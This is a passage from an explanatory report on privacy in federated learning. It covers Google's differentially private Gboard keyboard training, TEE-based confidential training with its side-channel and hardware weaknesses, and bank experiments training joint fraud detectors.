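2. The server gathers a large group of them, usually 6,500, and sends them the current model.
3. Each phone trains on its owner's stored typing, so that the model becomes more likely to suggest the words the owner actually typed next.
4. The phone clips its update and uploads it.
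5. The server adds up the updates, adds noise, divides by the number of phones and applies the result to the model.

Clipping caps an update's length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If an update is longer than the cap C, the phone shrinks every entry by the same factor:

clipped update = update × min(1, C / length)

Google limited the length of each phone's update to 5 for a British English model. An update with entries 6 and 8 has a length of 10, so the phone halves the entries to 3 and 4, which gives a length of 5. However much Alice types, her phone can change the total by at most 5, and the average over 6,500 phones by less than 0.001.

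With more phones in each round, a model can tolerate more noise without losing accuracy. On several language models, Google compared rounds of 500 phones and noise of 0.54 times the cap to rounds of 6,500 phones and noise of 7 times the cap. The models trained with the larger groups were just as accurate or slightly better, despite 13 times as much noise.

### Why random selection was unavailable

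The usual privacy proof requires each round's participants to be drawn secretly and at random, which was possible in FP-Fed's simulated training of a tracker detector. In *Practical and Private (Deep) Learning Without Sampling or Shuffling*, Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues (2021) explain that drawing participants this way allows the noise to be reduced roughly in proportion to the share of the population drawn. With 6,500 phones out of an estimated 4.2 million in Spain, that share would be 0.15%.

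In September 2026, Daly and colleagues published figures for a Japanese model that the older system had trained over 38 days. Of the 35.5 million phones available at some point, only 8.5 million (23.9%) contributed. Another 20.5 million never received a task, and 6.5 million received at least one but never finished any. Phones connect when their owners plug them in, and the server was more likely to pick those that were available often or at unpopular times.

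*Federated Learning with Formal Differential Privacy Guarantees* (McMahan and Thakurta, 2022) gives an example of the problem. If a round needs 1,000 phones and only 1,000 are available, the server must either take them all, which leaves no randomness in which phones are chosen, or wait.

In 2020 Google started clipping updates and adding noise for a Spanish-language model. Without random selection, the formal privacy guarantee was too loose to be very meaningful, so the engineers tested whether the model had memorised text.

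### Noise that cancels between rounds

DP-FTRL (differentially private follow-the-regularised-leader), which Kairouz and colleagues published in 2021, does not need random selection. It uses the fact that, in the simplest form of training, the model after any round is the starting model plus the running total of updates. An error in one round's update does little harm if the running total stays accurate.

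If the server adds separate noise in every round, the errors pile up in the running total. DP-FTRL instead adds noise to the sums of whole blocks of rounds, and builds each running total from as few blocks as possible. Suppose the true updates to one parameter over four rounds are 5, 3, 6 and 2:

| After round | True total | Blocks used | Noise in the blocks | Total the model receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
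| 1 | 5 | Round 1 | +2 | 7 |
| 2 | 8 | Rounds 1–2 | −1 | 7 |
| 3 | 14 | Rounds 1–2, round 3 | −1, +3 | 16 |
| 4 | 16 | Rounds 1–4 | +1 | 17 |

In round 2, the true update is 3, but the parameter does not move because the server subtracts the first round's noise of 2 and adds new noise of −1. After round 4, the total contains one noise value instead of four.

Over 2,000 rounds, a running total never needs more than ten blocks. But one phone's update can enter up to 11 blocks, so each block needs more noise than a single round would. If each phone contributes only once, the noise in the running total still reaches only about 10 times what a single round would need, compared with about 45 times if every round had separate noise.

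The guarantee also depends on how often a phone contributes, so each phone keeps a timer and does not report for the same model again until the timer runs out. The timer was set to 24 hours for the first Spanish model and two to six days for later ones. A phone can follow this rule without knowing anything about the other phones.

### How Google counts the budget

Google uses a version of differential privacy called zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP), which Mark Bun and Thomas Steinke developed in *Concentrated Differential Privacy* (2016). Where ordinary differential privacy limits the change in every result's probability, zCDP limits an average of that change. Let r be the probability of a result with the device's data divided by its probability without them. Training satisfies ρ-zCDP if, for every number α above 1,

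ln(average of r^α) / (α − 1) ≤ ρ × α

The average covers all the results that training without the device could produce, and the same limit must hold when training with and without the device are swapped. A larger α gives more weight to large ratios. The privacy budget is ρ (rho), and a smaller ρ gives a stricter guarantee.

For noise with the usual bell-shaped distribution, ρ is easy to calculate. If one phone can change a sum by at most s, and the noise has a standard deviation of σ, then

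ρ = s² / (2σ²)

The ρ values of separate releases add up. With noise of 7 times the cap, a block that contains one contribution from a phone has a ρ of 1/98, or about 0.01. A block with two contributions from that phone has a ρ four times as large, because the phone can move the block's sum twice as far.

In February 2022 McMahan and Thakurta announced a next-word model for Spanish in Spain. To their knowledge, it was the first production neural network trained directly on user data with a formal privacy guarantee. Training took 2,000 rounds over six days, with 6,500 phones per round. A phone could contribute up to six times, at least 313 rounds apart. Adding up all the blocks that these contributions can enter gives 79/98, or about 0.81, the ρ that Google reported.

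A ρ value converts to the more familiar ε and δ by the formula

ε = ρ + 2 × √(ρ × ln(1/δ))

With δ at 10⁻¹⁰, the logarithm is 23.0 and ε is 0.81 + 2 × √18.7, or about 9.4. A tighter calculation gives 8.9, the value Xu and Zhang (2024) report in *Advances in private training for production on-device language models*.

With an ε of 8.9, one device's data can change the probability of a result by a factor of up to about 7,300. In the worst case, a kind of model with a 0.01% chance of appearing without Alice's phone could have a 73% chance with it. Somebody who saw such a model would have strong evidence that her phone took part. Xu and Zhang point to research suggesting that real models leak less. The guarantee covers everything one device contributed, so it applies to Alice's phone and tablet separately.

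### Budgets from 2022 to 2026

In 2023 Google lengthened the Spanish timer to six days, which cut a phone's maximum contributions from six to three. Each of the three is the phone's only contribution in ten blocks, and one larger block contains two of them, so the total is 30 + 2² = 34 and ρ is 34/98, or 0.35. The new model's suggestions were slightly better than the old one's.

Google also found better noise patterns than blocks. In one production model, a pattern calculated in advance cut ρ from 0.52 to 0.24 with no other change. But the server had to store hundreds of past lists of noise, each as long as the model. McMahan, Xu and Zhang reduced this to four lists in *A Hassle-free Algorithm for Private Learning in Practice* (2024). In each round, the server subtracts part of the earlier noise, and the effect of old noise gradually fades.

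| Model | Published | ρ | ε at δ = 10⁻¹⁰ | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain, next word | 2022 | 0.81 | 8.9 | McMahan and Thakurta |
| Spain, next word | 2023 | 0.35 | 5.37 | Xu and colleagues |
| Portugal, next word | 2023 | 1.86 | 13.69 | Xu and colleagues |
| Brazil, next word | 2024 | 0.0144 | 0.994 | Xu and Zhang |
| English, ranking of suggestions | By 2025 | 0.29 | 4.84 | McMahan and colleagues |
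| Mexico, ranking of suggestions | By 2025 | 1.39 | 11.58 | McMahan and colleagues |
| English, production model | 2026 | 0.641 | About 8.3 by the formula | Daly and colleagues |

Population size explains much of the spread. Portugal has an estimated 830,000 eligible phones, so with 6,500 in each round, the server would run out of fresh ones after about 128 rounds. In practice, some phones took part again after 54 rounds and could contribute up to eight times. In Brazil, which has about 16.6 million eligible phones, Google used more than 12,000 per round and let each contribute at most twice in 2,000 rounds, which allowed enough noise to bring ε just below 1. Speakers of less common languages therefore got weaker protection.

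By May 2025 Google had replaced every federated Gboard language model trained without differential privacy. The 2026 privacy budget for English is higher than the earlier English model's, although the two models may not do the same job. Long training also uses up budget, and one English run on the older system took 8,616 rounds over 85 days.

Each budget also covers only one model. Two next-word models and two ranking models for Spain have published ρ values of 0.81, 0.35, 0.89 and 0.20. A phone that contributed to all four as often as the rules allowed would have a combined ρ of 2.25, which the formula converts to an ε of about 16.6. *How to DP-fy ML* calls protection reasonable only up to an ε of 10. Google's figures also don't count a modest amount of trial training done to choose settings.

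The noise barely affected quality. People chose suggestions from a US English model with a ρ of 1.31 only 0.39% less often than those from the earlier model without noise, and its predictions were 0.11% more accurate. Differential privacy suits a keyboard better than a detector because a keyboard needs to learn phrases that thousands of people use and should not learn a phrase that only one person types.

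### Synthetic text instead of some user data

Training on public text can replace some of the training rounds on phones, which uses less of the privacy budget. *Synthetic and federated* (Xu and Zhang, 2025) describes how Google used large language models, trained on publicly accessible data, to make better training data. Without access to anyone's typing, the models picked out web text on topics that people might discuss on their phones, rewrote articles as chats, and invented conversations such as messages to family.

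Small keyboard models first trained on this text predicted the next word 22.8% better, in relative terms, than models first trained on ordinary web pages. After both kinds had trained on phones, the advantage was slight. Xu and Zhang still call private training on user data critical for launching the small models.

User data also indirectly influences the larger proofreading model. Google trains a small model on phones with differential privacy and uses it to help decide which synthetic examples resemble real typing. Those examples then get more weight when Google trains the proofreading model. Further processing cannot weaken the small model's privacy guarantee, so this use does not expose the phones' data any further.

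### Reading typed words from an update

The server adds all the noise after the updates arrive, so its operators could still read an individual update. Suliman and Leith (2022) showed in *Two Models are Better than One* how much such an update could reveal when a phone sent it without noise.

The researchers extracted the next-word model from the Gboard app and trained it themselves on 16 to 256 short sentences from a public collection of text messages. They then compared the model before and after training, as an honest-but-curious server could. They did not intercept any of Google's traffic.

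The attack is a version of reading a label from the sign of a gradient. In a keyboard model, every word the user types is a label. The last layer has one parameter for each of the 9,502 words in the dictionary, and training pushes the parameters of typed words in the opposite direction from the rest. After training on "learning online is not so private", exactly six parameters had moved in the direction of typed words, one for each word in the sentence.

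To put the words in order, Suliman and Leith started a sentence with each recovered word and had the updated model extend it one word at a time from the recovered list. They kept the sentences whose probability rose most from the old model to the new one. They recovered the words accurately whether the phone trained for one pass or many, but recovered whole sentences best after many passes, because the model had then adapted closely to the text. Words outside the dictionary, such as unusual names and slang, appeared only as "unknown".

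Noise added on the phone helped less than expected. In one test the attack returned about 600 words, about 300 of them real, but the real words had caused larger changes, so a simple cut-off removed most of the false ones. Noise strong enough to stop the attack also ruined the model. However, the updates were not clipped, so the noise levels do not correspond to any ε, and the test does not show that the attack defeats a stated privacy guarantee.

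Google researchers Eichner, Ramage and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Confidential Federated Computations* that a dishonest provider could learn a great deal about a participant from updates that the server has not yet combined.

### Where Google masked the updates

For most models, internal rules protected the individual updates. According to Google's white paper *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023), a team separate from Gboard ran the service, which combined updates immediately without logging them or giving anyone access. Changes required code review and approval from several people. Gboard's engineers could see the model only after each round's updates had gone into it. The service also discarded internet addresses before combining the updates. These rules reduced the chance of abuse, but an operator who broke them could still have used the attack.

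Secure aggregation hides each update behind a mask that works only on whole numbers, so each phone first converts its update to whole numbers. It multiplies the clipped update by a large factor, mixes the entries so that none is very large, and randomly rounds each entry up or down. Rounding can make the update slightly longer than the clipping limit, so Google uses the greater length to calculate the privacy budget.

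In June 2023 Google launched its first language model with both masks and DP-FTRL, a next-word model for US English. Its ρ was 0.25, compared with 1.31 for a version without masks. The improvement came from training for about half as many rounds and having phones wait six days between contributions instead of two, not from the masks. The Spanish model had a worse ρ with masks (0.52) than without them (0.35).

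The masks considerably weaken the attack by Suliman and Leith because the server receives only a total from thousands of phones. That total can show that somebody typed a word but not who typed it.

The main drawback was speed. Xu and colleagues describe training with masks as notably slower, and strong noise made the problem worse because it requires thousands of phones in every round. Google had hoped to combine masks and noise in more models during 2023. In February 2024, when Gboard had more than 30 language models with differential privacy, Xu and Zhang still named only the US English and Spanish models as having masks. Google also used masks for a small English model that helps decide when to correct a keystroke.

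### What users could not check

Phone owners could opt out of training and, with considerable effort, inspect the phone software to see whether it applied the masks. But they had no way to verify the server's program, as Daly and colleagues acknowledged in 2026. Although Google published much of the code, this did not show what its servers were running.

This matters most for the noise. Every ε in the table depends on the server having added the stated amount of noise to the total and used the exact total for nothing else. A phone receives the same kind of model whether or not the server did this. The protection from the masks also depended on the server following the protocol.

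Having the phones add the noise would have reduced this dependence, and Google did this for the Android feature that suggests which text to select. But Daly and colleagues wrote in their 2024 review that the noise was too small to provide a meaningful formal guarantee without random selection, so Google again relied on tests for memorised text. The 2023 white paper described outside verification as a future possibility, and Google is pursuing it with secure hardware in its newer system.

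## The newer Google keyboard system: encrypted raw data in secure hardware

In Google's newer keyboard system, phones encrypt their training data, which is text that people typed, and upload it to Google instead of computing updates themselves. The training runs on Google's servers inside trusted execution environments (TEEs). Daly and colleagues described the system in September 2026, after Google had used it to train Gboard models.

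Google started with a simpler task, finding new words for the keyboard's dictionary. Its earlier method added noise on each phone and needed millions of people typing the same language. *Improving Gboard language models via private federated analytics* (Sun and Sun, 2024) announced experiments with TEEs to serve smaller languages. *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* (Van Overveldt and Ramage, 2025) reported the first real use. Phones uploaded encrypted lists of missing words, and a program in a TEE released only the common ones. It found 3,600 Indonesian words in two days, where the earlier method took weeks. The earlier method limited what a prying server could learn to ε = 10 per device per day, while the new one guaranteed ε of about 1.1 per device per week.

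### From the phone to the model

Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025), in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*, give the fullest account of the machinery, which Google first built for statistics. Daly and colleagues adapted it to training, which works like this:

1. Google's engineers write a training program and put it in an access policy, a file that names the only programs allowed to read the uploads. They record the policy in a public log.
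2. A phone that is charging and on wi-fi asks for an encryption key. The key comes from a key service, a program that itself runs in a group of TEEs. Anyone can encrypt with this key, but only the key service holds the matching key that decrypts.
3. The phone checks that the key comes from a genuine TEE and that the public log contains both the key service's program and the access policy. If a check fails, it uploads nothing.
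4. The phone encrypts its training data, attaches the policy in a way that nobody can undo, and uploads the result. Its work is then finished.
5. Once enough uploads have arrived, Google starts the training program in a TEE. The key service checks that the hardware reports exactly the program in the policy, and only then releases the decryption keys.
6. In each round, the program picks a group of uploads and shares the work among other TEEs, which compute the updates that the phones used to compute. It then clips the updates, adds them up and adds noise with a version of DP-FTRL, the method from the older system.
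7. The noisy model leaves the TEE. The uploads and the individual updates do not.

Because of the key service, the phone doesn't have to check every machine that will later handle its data. Some of those machines may not be running yet when the phone uploads the data.

This arrangement defeats some attacks that worked on older designs. A malicious server gains little by altering the model, because its operators never receive the updates that would contain the records. An attacker also gains little by filling a round with fake phones, because one program adds all the noise.

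### What outsiders can check

The access policy contains the full text of the Python training program and fingerprints of the software that runs it. Anyone can read the program, compile the published source code of that software and check that the fingerprints match. The log, called Rekor, is designed so that nobody can alter an entry unnoticed. It also stops Google from showing auditors one policy and giving Alice's phone another.

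Daly and colleagues give a sample policy whose program stops with an error if training would exceed a ρ of 0.58, which is an ε of about 7.9 at a δ of 10⁻¹⁰ by the formula used for the older models. Outsiders can use such a policy to verify the limit, but if Google reports that a particular run used less, they have to rely on that report. They also have to check the policy for other programs that read the data, since each may use up its own privacy budget.

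Google's engineers may keep one step secret, the one that transforms each person's data separately before training. The privacy guarantee still holds because the public program then limits each person's contribution, whatever the secret step did to the data.

Every figure that leaves the TEE needs noise, even one that looks harmless. Cheu and colleagues illustrate this with a counting program that sets its noise level from the 83rd percentile of the number of categories each phone contributes to. Suppose Alice's phone contributes either to "normal" alone or to both "normal" and "embarrassing". The operator adds 82 fake uploads with one category and 17 with two. The 83rd smallest of the 100 uploads then has the same number of categories as Alice's, so the noise level reveals whether she contributed to "embarrassing". Google's program therefore chooses that setting with differential privacy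 too.

### Why each result can leave only once

Noise does not protect people's data if the operator can run the same program on it many times, because averaging the results cancels out the noise. If the true total is 12 and the noise has a typical size of 10, a single result is a poor estimate of the total, but the average of 10,000 results with fresh noise would be within about 0.1 of it.

The key service therefore keeps a record of each program's progress, and the program can release a result only by updating that record in the same step. Suppose a program publishes a model every ten rounds, and the machine crashes in round 206. The program may restart from the encrypted state it saved after any round from 200 to 205, but no earlier, because it would then publish the model from round 200 a second time with different noise.

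Such records are hard to protect in secure hardware. Takagi and Hasegawa (2025) point out in *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* that if a TEE saves its state to an ordinary disk, the machine's operator can trick it by supplying an old copy. DP-FTRL is especially vulnerable because its noise is correlated across rounds. An operator who repeated a round with different participants could work out the earlier noise and subtract it.

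Google's key service keeps its records in memory instead of on disk. Several TEEs hold identical copies of the records and the decryption keys, so an operator who wipes the records also destroys the keys and makes the uploads unreadable. Takagi and Hasegawa, of the Japanese company LY Corporation, object that designs of this type put a lot of complex code inside the hardware, where bugs are dangerous and it is difficult to prove fully that the code is correct. They propose leaving training on the phones and using a small TEE program only to combine the updates. In each round, a random selection of phones would check that the server had not rewritten its history. A cheating server would succeed only if it controlled enough of the selected phones, and they estimate the chance of that at around 1 in 100 million. Their design would keep the typing on the phone, but most of the practical problems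 of training there would remain.

### Whether this is still federated learning

In 2020, Google Research promised in *Federated Analytics* to learn from data on people's devices "without any of the raw data leaving the devices". The new system does not do this, and it also fails to meet the standard definition of federated learning, from the 2019 survey by Kairouz and colleagues, which required that raw data be "stored locally and not exchanged or transferred".

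In 2024 Daly and colleagues proposed a different definition. It still describes many clients solving a machine-learning problem together under a coordinating provider, but it no longer specifies where the data are. A complete system should let clients keep full control over their data, which programs may use them and how well those programs anonymise the results. Providers should also offer "appropriate transparency and control". Kairouz and McMahan, who had worked on the old definition, helped write the new one.

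The best argument for the change is that keeping data on the phone did not guarantee their privacy. Suliman and Leith recovered typed sentences from the updates of a Gboard model, and for most models only Google's internal rules stopped its staff from doing the same. In the new system, staff can read neither the typing nor the updates as long as the hardware works, and outsiders can check that the program adds noise. By the new definition, many systems that keep data local look incomplete. For example, DÏoT keeps traffic records on home routers, but the routers' owners cannot control or check what the service provider does with the updates.

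The argument against the newer system is that a failure exposes more. If the old system failed, an attacker got updates, or only their sum where Google used masks. If the TEEs fail, the attacker gets the text, which is why Kairouz and colleagues advised against such uploads in 2019. The new definition also fits poorly with data minimisation, one of the privacy principles that Daly and colleagues list alongside it. Their first example of that principle is sending the provider small, focused updates "rather than raw data".

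Users also have less control than the definition suggests. In 2024 Daly and colleagues set a goal that future systems let people read a plain summary of each computation and choose which ones to join, or let an organisation they trust choose for them. The 2026 system gives users only the same opt-out as the older one. Google's engineers write the policies, and the phone's software accepts them on the owner's behalf.

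Daly and colleagues conceded in 2024 that calling a system federated had never been enough to describe its privacy. The name matters more for consent, because somebody who agreed to help improve the keyboard on the understanding that her typing would stay on her phone did not agree to the new system, even if it protects her better against Google's own staff. A company that makes this change should tell its users plainly rather than rely on a definition few of them will read.

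### More phones and less noise

The new system collects the uploads before training starts, so the program can plan the whole training run. It can use every upload about equally often and space uses of the same upload as far apart as possible, which reduces the noise needed for a given privacy budget.

Daly and colleagues compared the two systems on several keyboard models, all with 6,500 phones per round:

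| | Older system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| **Japanese model, 3,000 rounds** | | |
| Phones whose data the training used | 8.5 million | 17.8 million |
| Time | 38 days | About 6 days to collect the uploads, plus training |
| **English model, 5,000 rounds** | | |
| Most rounds that one phone contributed to | 8 | 3 |
| Fewest rounds between two contributions | 561 | 1,822 |
| Noise needed for ρ = 0.232 (multiple of the clipping limit) | 9.54 | 5.16 |
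| **English models in the live test** | | |
| ρ | 0.641 | 0.215 |
| ε at δ = 10⁻¹⁰, by the formula | About 8.3 | About 4.7 |
| Training time | 2 months | 3 weeks |

For English, the program has 11.8 million uploads and uses 6,500 per round, so it can run for about 1,800 rounds before reusing any. Over 5,000 rounds, it doesn't need to use any phone's data more than three times.

In the older Japanese run, 8.5 million phones took part, under a quarter of the 35.5 million available. In the new system, phones rarely failed to finish, because preparing an upload takes far less work than training. The vast majority of available phones that had not uploaded by the time training started had no suitable data. The new model is also fairer, because its training used all 17.8 million uploads and did not favour phones that were often available.

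In the live test, 3.5 million devices used each version of the English model. The best model from the new system roughly matched Google's existing one on typing speed and on how often people changed the keyboard's suggestions, with a third of the privacy budget. Although ε fell by less than half, the factor by which one phone's data could change the probability of a result, in the worst case, fell from about 4,000 to about 110. Daly and colleagues recalculated the old model's budget using the same type of noise, so the comparison is fair to it.

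The privacy budget could shrink further. Google's operators can see which encrypted uploads each round uses, though not what is in them. If the program hid which ones it used, for example by fetching more uploads than it needs, the privacy proof could rely on random selection, which the older system never achieved. Daly and colleagues also tried only one combination of settings per model.

The new system has not yet trained larger models than phones can. Phones can train only about 10 to 20 million parameters, which was a main reason for moving the work off them. The largest models trained in the TEEs so far have 10 million parameters, and were trained on as few as 14 machines. Much larger models would probably need graphics processors inside the protected hardware and faster connections between machines. The policy can name any Python program, so the system could also train a malware or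 phishing detector, but Google has so far described only keyboard models.

### Leaks around the encryption

In March 2026, Bell-Clark, Cheu and colleagues at Google showed in *Hardening Confidential Federated Compute against Side-channel Attacks* how an insider could use side channels to get around the TEEs' protection on the company's own platform. They studied programs that count things by category, such as which apps people use on which kind of phone.

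The first leak comes from the length of encrypted messages. Each TEE counts part of the data and sends its table to another TEE, which adds the tables up. The table lists only categories that occurred, so a new category makes the message longer. Suppose an insider fills one TEE with fake uploads from Android users of five apps, including Reddit, and adds Alice's upload. If Alice also uses Reddit on Android, the message is 190 bytes long. If she uses Reddit on an iPhone, it is 217 bytes. The insider can tell which phone she uses without decrypting anything. The noise doesn't prevent this, because the program adds it only to the final table.

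The other leak is memory use. A program that stores a growing table reserves more memory each time the table fills up. An insider can add fake uploads until one more entry would trigger an increase, then add Alice's. If the machine's ordinary monitoring tools show a jump in memory use, her upload added a new entry.

Bell-Clark and colleagues designed a remedy for each leak. The one for message length, which Google has already added to its published code, pads every message with a random number of extra bytes, chosen so that the length itself satisfies differential privacy. The extra traffic, as a share of the message, halves each time the number of categories doubles. For memory, they propose randomizing when the table grows, but they have not reported building this into the system. Both remedies limit the leaks without removing them, and their ε adds to the ε of the published result.

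They left four other channels to future research: the timing of messages, the memory addresses a program reads or writes, the addresses it fetches instructions from, and the addresses where its data change. An insider needs full control of the host machine to observe the last three, but tools for doing so exist. AMD's hardware always encrypts the same data at the same address in the same way, so an observer can tell when the data change. Newer AMD chips have a feature that hides the encrypted data from the host.

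The counting attacks may not carry over directly to training, because an update has the same length whatever its owner typed. Memory access patterns could be a bigger problem in training. A language model usually keeps a separate list of numbers for every word, and training on a sentence means reading the lists for its words. An insider who could see which lists the program read might learn which words Alice typed. McMahan and colleagues noticed the same weakness in 2016 in updates sent over the network, but here the leak would come from the server's memory. Bell-Clark and colleagues did not test this attack. The secret step that Google's engineers may add is another concern, since someone could write it to run slightly longer whenever it processes a certain word.

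In *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, Gascón and Raykova (2026) expect researchers to find new side channels and write that data should stay safe even if a TEE fails. Their system for Google adds a second barrier. Phones encrypt their figures so that the server can add them up without decrypting them, and groups of phones help decrypt only the noisy total. Google is using the system to measure how well Android's on-device safety classifiers work. The system does not protect the keyboard's training data, because the training program has to read the text. Phones could go back to computing updates and encrypt those instead, but that would bring back the limits on what phones can train.

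### When the hardware itself fails

All the checks depend on attestation. An attacker who can forge it could make an ordinary computer pass as a TEE and receive the decryption keys.

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University presented such an attack, called TEE.fail. According to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), the attacker puts a small device between a memory chip and its slot on the motherboard and must also have taken over the operating system. The attack takes three minutes. The Hacker News (2025) quotes the researchers as saying they had in some cases extracted the secret attestation keys of fully updated machines. The attack worked against both technologies that Google's system uses, AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX.

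AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no fix for this because physical attacks are outside the scope of SEV-SNP, and Intel takes the same position in *TEE.fail* (2025). This is a serious gap here, because the data are meant to be hidden from Google, which owns the servers. An attacker would still need access to a data centre, control of a server's software and a willingness to tamper with hardware. An employee who only looked through stored uploads would find nothing but encrypted data.

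*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, May 2026) describes an attack that uses only software, without opening the machine, to extract the secret from which AMD's first generation of SEV-SNP processors derive their signing keys. An attacker who controls the host can then forge a valid proof for any firmware version. Google's access policies set a minimum firmware version, which normally keeps out machines with known flaws, but a forged proof can satisfy any minimum. Updating the firmware afterwards doesn't help, because the secret is built into the chip. The safest response for a system like Google's would be to stop trusting that generation of processors.

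The keys also expire, so someone who later breaks into the key service will not find expired keys there. But the service takes the time from the operator's own clock, and Cheu and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders cannot verify the expiry. They argue that the operator has a reason to keep the clock accurate, because phones refuse keys that seem expired or not yet valid. That reason disappears once the operator has collected all the data it wants. Even then, an operator who stopped the clock could run only the approved programs on the data, as long as the hardware remained secure.

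Cheu and colleagues also assume that the chip maker and the operator act independently. The phone accepts a proof because it is signed by a key that AMD or Intel certified. If a manufacturer certified a false key, by mistake or under pressure, the phone could not detect it. Users must therefore trust a chip maker as well as Google, though their data would usually be exposed only if both failed.

### Who reads the log

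The phone checks that an access policy is in the public log, but not whether the program in the policy is safe. If Google published a policy whose program added too little noise, phones would accept it, and their owners would be protected only if someone noticed. Van Overveldt and Ramage likewise write that third parties could discover any subversion.

Finding a subtle mistake requires understanding both Python and differential privacy. A program could clip the updates correctly and still add the wrong amount of noise, for instance by miscounting how often a phone contributes. Daly and colleagues themselves warned in 2024 that policies would have to stay simple enough for people to interpret. Google has published a step-by-step guide to checking the records and has invited outside researchers to use it. Lagzdin and Ramage (2025), in *Toward provably private insights into AI use*, repeated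 the invitation when Google began using the platform to analyse transcripts from its Recorder app. Neither announcement names an outside group that has checked the records.

The log covers what runs on the servers, but Google supplies the phone software that does the checks. Someone who doubts that software would still have to inspect the app.

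## Banks training a joint fraud detector

Google's keyboard models draw on millions of phones, so no single contributor stands out much. A joint fraud detector may have two, five or thirteen participants, who all know one another. The banks' customers are at risk, but they don't take part in the training.

### What one bank can't see

Suppose Alice pays $15,000 to a supplier that turns out to be fake. Her bank sees an established customer paying an invoice. The receiving bank sees the money arrive in an account that is five hours old. The payment network between them has names, addresses, an amount and a time. The payment looks far more suspicious with all of these facts than with any one party's information alone. In a test on artificial data by the Bank for International Settlements and the Bank of England, analysing the whole payment system helped banks and payment firms find 12% more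 illicit accounts, according to The Paypers.

A bank can also lack examples of an entire kind of fraud. Upadhyay, Tickoo and colleagues, in *Project AIKYA*, point out that a bank serving mainly Asia may not have the data to recognise fraud patterns common in North America.

Researchers call data horizontally split when each bank holds the same fields about different customers. Federated averaging suits this case because every bank can train a model with the same inputs, and one bank's model can then detect frauds that only the others have seen. Data are vertically split when each party holds different facts about the same payment, as with Alice's payment. Plain averaging can't combine those facts, so the parties need a way to compute on one another's data without reading them.

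### Swift's experiments

Swift is a cooperative that carries payment messages between more than 11,500 institutions. Swift (2025) announced in September that it had run experiments with 13 of them, including ANZ, BNY and Intesa Sanpaolo. They used federated learning to train a joint model on ten million artificial transactions. The model was twice as effective at identifying known frauds as one trained on a single institution's data. In a separate test, the participants checked intelligence about suspicious accounts with one another in real time.

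"Twice as effective" could mean a rise from 20% of frauds to 40%, or from 45% to 90%. The announcement gives neither the detection rates nor the number of false alarms, which matters because a detector can catch more frauds just by flagging more payments. It also doesn't compare the joint model with one trained on pooled data.

Google Cloud worked on the technology, and *Google Cloud and Swift pioneer advanced AI and federated learning tech* (Dave and Santhanagopalan, 2024) set out the plan beforehand. Swift would send its existing anomaly detector to the banks, and each would train it on its own payments and past frauds. The server combining the updates would run in a trusted execution environment (TEE). Secure aggregation would also mask the updates, hiding which bank had contributed what even if the TEE's protection failed.

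Both protections are meant to guard against whoever runs the server. The banks receive the improved model, and the plan doesn't mention adding noise to limit what they could learn from it. Swift's later announcement refers only to "privacy-enhancing technologies", so it doesn't confirm which parts of the plan the banks tested.

Swift said it would bring in more institutions and then run a second phase on real transactions. No results from that phase appear to be public as of December 2026.

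### Project AIKYA and the NVIDIA study

J.P. Morgan and BNY published a smaller test, Project AIKYA, in August 2025. Two simulated banks each started with a small neural network that had already learned to detect one kind of fraud. Bank 1's model detected payments made far from where the customer should be, and Bank 2's detected large payments from very new accounts. When the server averaged the two models, both banks got worse, even at detecting the fraud they had previously recognised. Averaging separately trained models can have this effect, as McMahan and colleagues found with handwritten digits. The banks then retrained locally between further rounds of averaging, and by the fourth round both detected both kinds of fraud.

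The project used no noise, secure aggregation or other privacy technology, as Upadhyay and colleagues state. The banks also had to put their figures on a common scale before training, so as a workaround each received a small extra dataset containing both kinds of fraud. Real banks would have to agree on that scale without showing each other their data, which the white paper lists as an open problem. FP-Fed, the tracker detector, solved this problem with noisy averages, but it had at least 10,000 participants, which helped mask each one's contribution.

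Some of the same people then worked with NVIDIA, the Royal Bank of Canada and the security company DeepTempo on a larger study, *Privacy-Preserving Federated Fraud Detection in Payment Transactions with NVIDIA FLARE* (Roth, Tickoo and colleagues, 2026). It simulated five banks with 200,000 payments each. It kept the two earlier kinds of fraud and added two more, long-dormant accounts that suddenly become active and unusual bursts of activity. No bank had examples of all four kinds.

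| | Project AIKYA | Roth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated banks | 2 | 5 |
| Fraudulent share of payments | 25–35% | 0.5–0.6% |
| Protection beyond data locality | None | Noise hiding single payments, in a separate test |
| One bank alone | Good on its own kind of fraud, poor on the other | F1 score 0.643 |
| Joint model | Detects both kinds | F1 score 0.903 |
| Pooled data | No score given | F1 score 0.925 |

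A fraud detector's alarms are less reliable when fraud is rare. If a detector catches 90% of frauds and wrongly flags 1% of honest payments, about 97% of its alarms are correct when 30% of payments are fraudulent, but only 31% are correct when 0.5% of payments are. We can therefore learn little from AIKYA's results about how many honest customers a bank would block. The second study is a much better guide.

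In the test with noise, each bank clipped the gradient of every payment and added the noise itself while training, so the privacy guarantee holds against the server as well as the other banks. After 100 rounds, the joint model scored 0.920 without noise, 0.889 at ε = 50, 0.879 at ε = 10 and 0.791 at ε = 1, where ε covers the whole run. Even at ε = 1, the strictest setting, the joint model scored higher than a bank training alone.

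The result is good for a handful of participants, but the noise hides only one payment at a time, so a customer with many payments is less well protected.

J.P. Morgan says in its summary of the study that the models shared "encrypted insights and updates". Roth and colleagues leave secure aggregation to later work, so this probably means ordinary encryption in transit, which the server removes. They propose secure aggregation to avoid relying on participants' honesty, although it would make a bank's false updates harder to notice.

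### What artificial fraud leaves untested

Some of the gain from joint training in these tests comes from how the data were generated. In the NVIDIA study, each bank's synthetic data lacked certain kinds of fraud, so a bank training alone was bound to do badly on them. The joint model scored above 0.94 on kinds of fraud missing from a bank's own data. Real banks would gain less from joint training if they already see most kinds of fraud, and Roth and colleagues expect fraud types to overlap more between real banks.

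The frauds also follow fixed rules, such as an account only hours old combined with an unusually large amount. Real fraudsters change their methods when banks block them, and banks often can't be sure which payments were fraudulent. Both studies added some wrong labels, but at random.

Artificial customers have no privacy to lose, and neither research team attacked its own model to see what leaked.

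### Asking about an account without seeing the list

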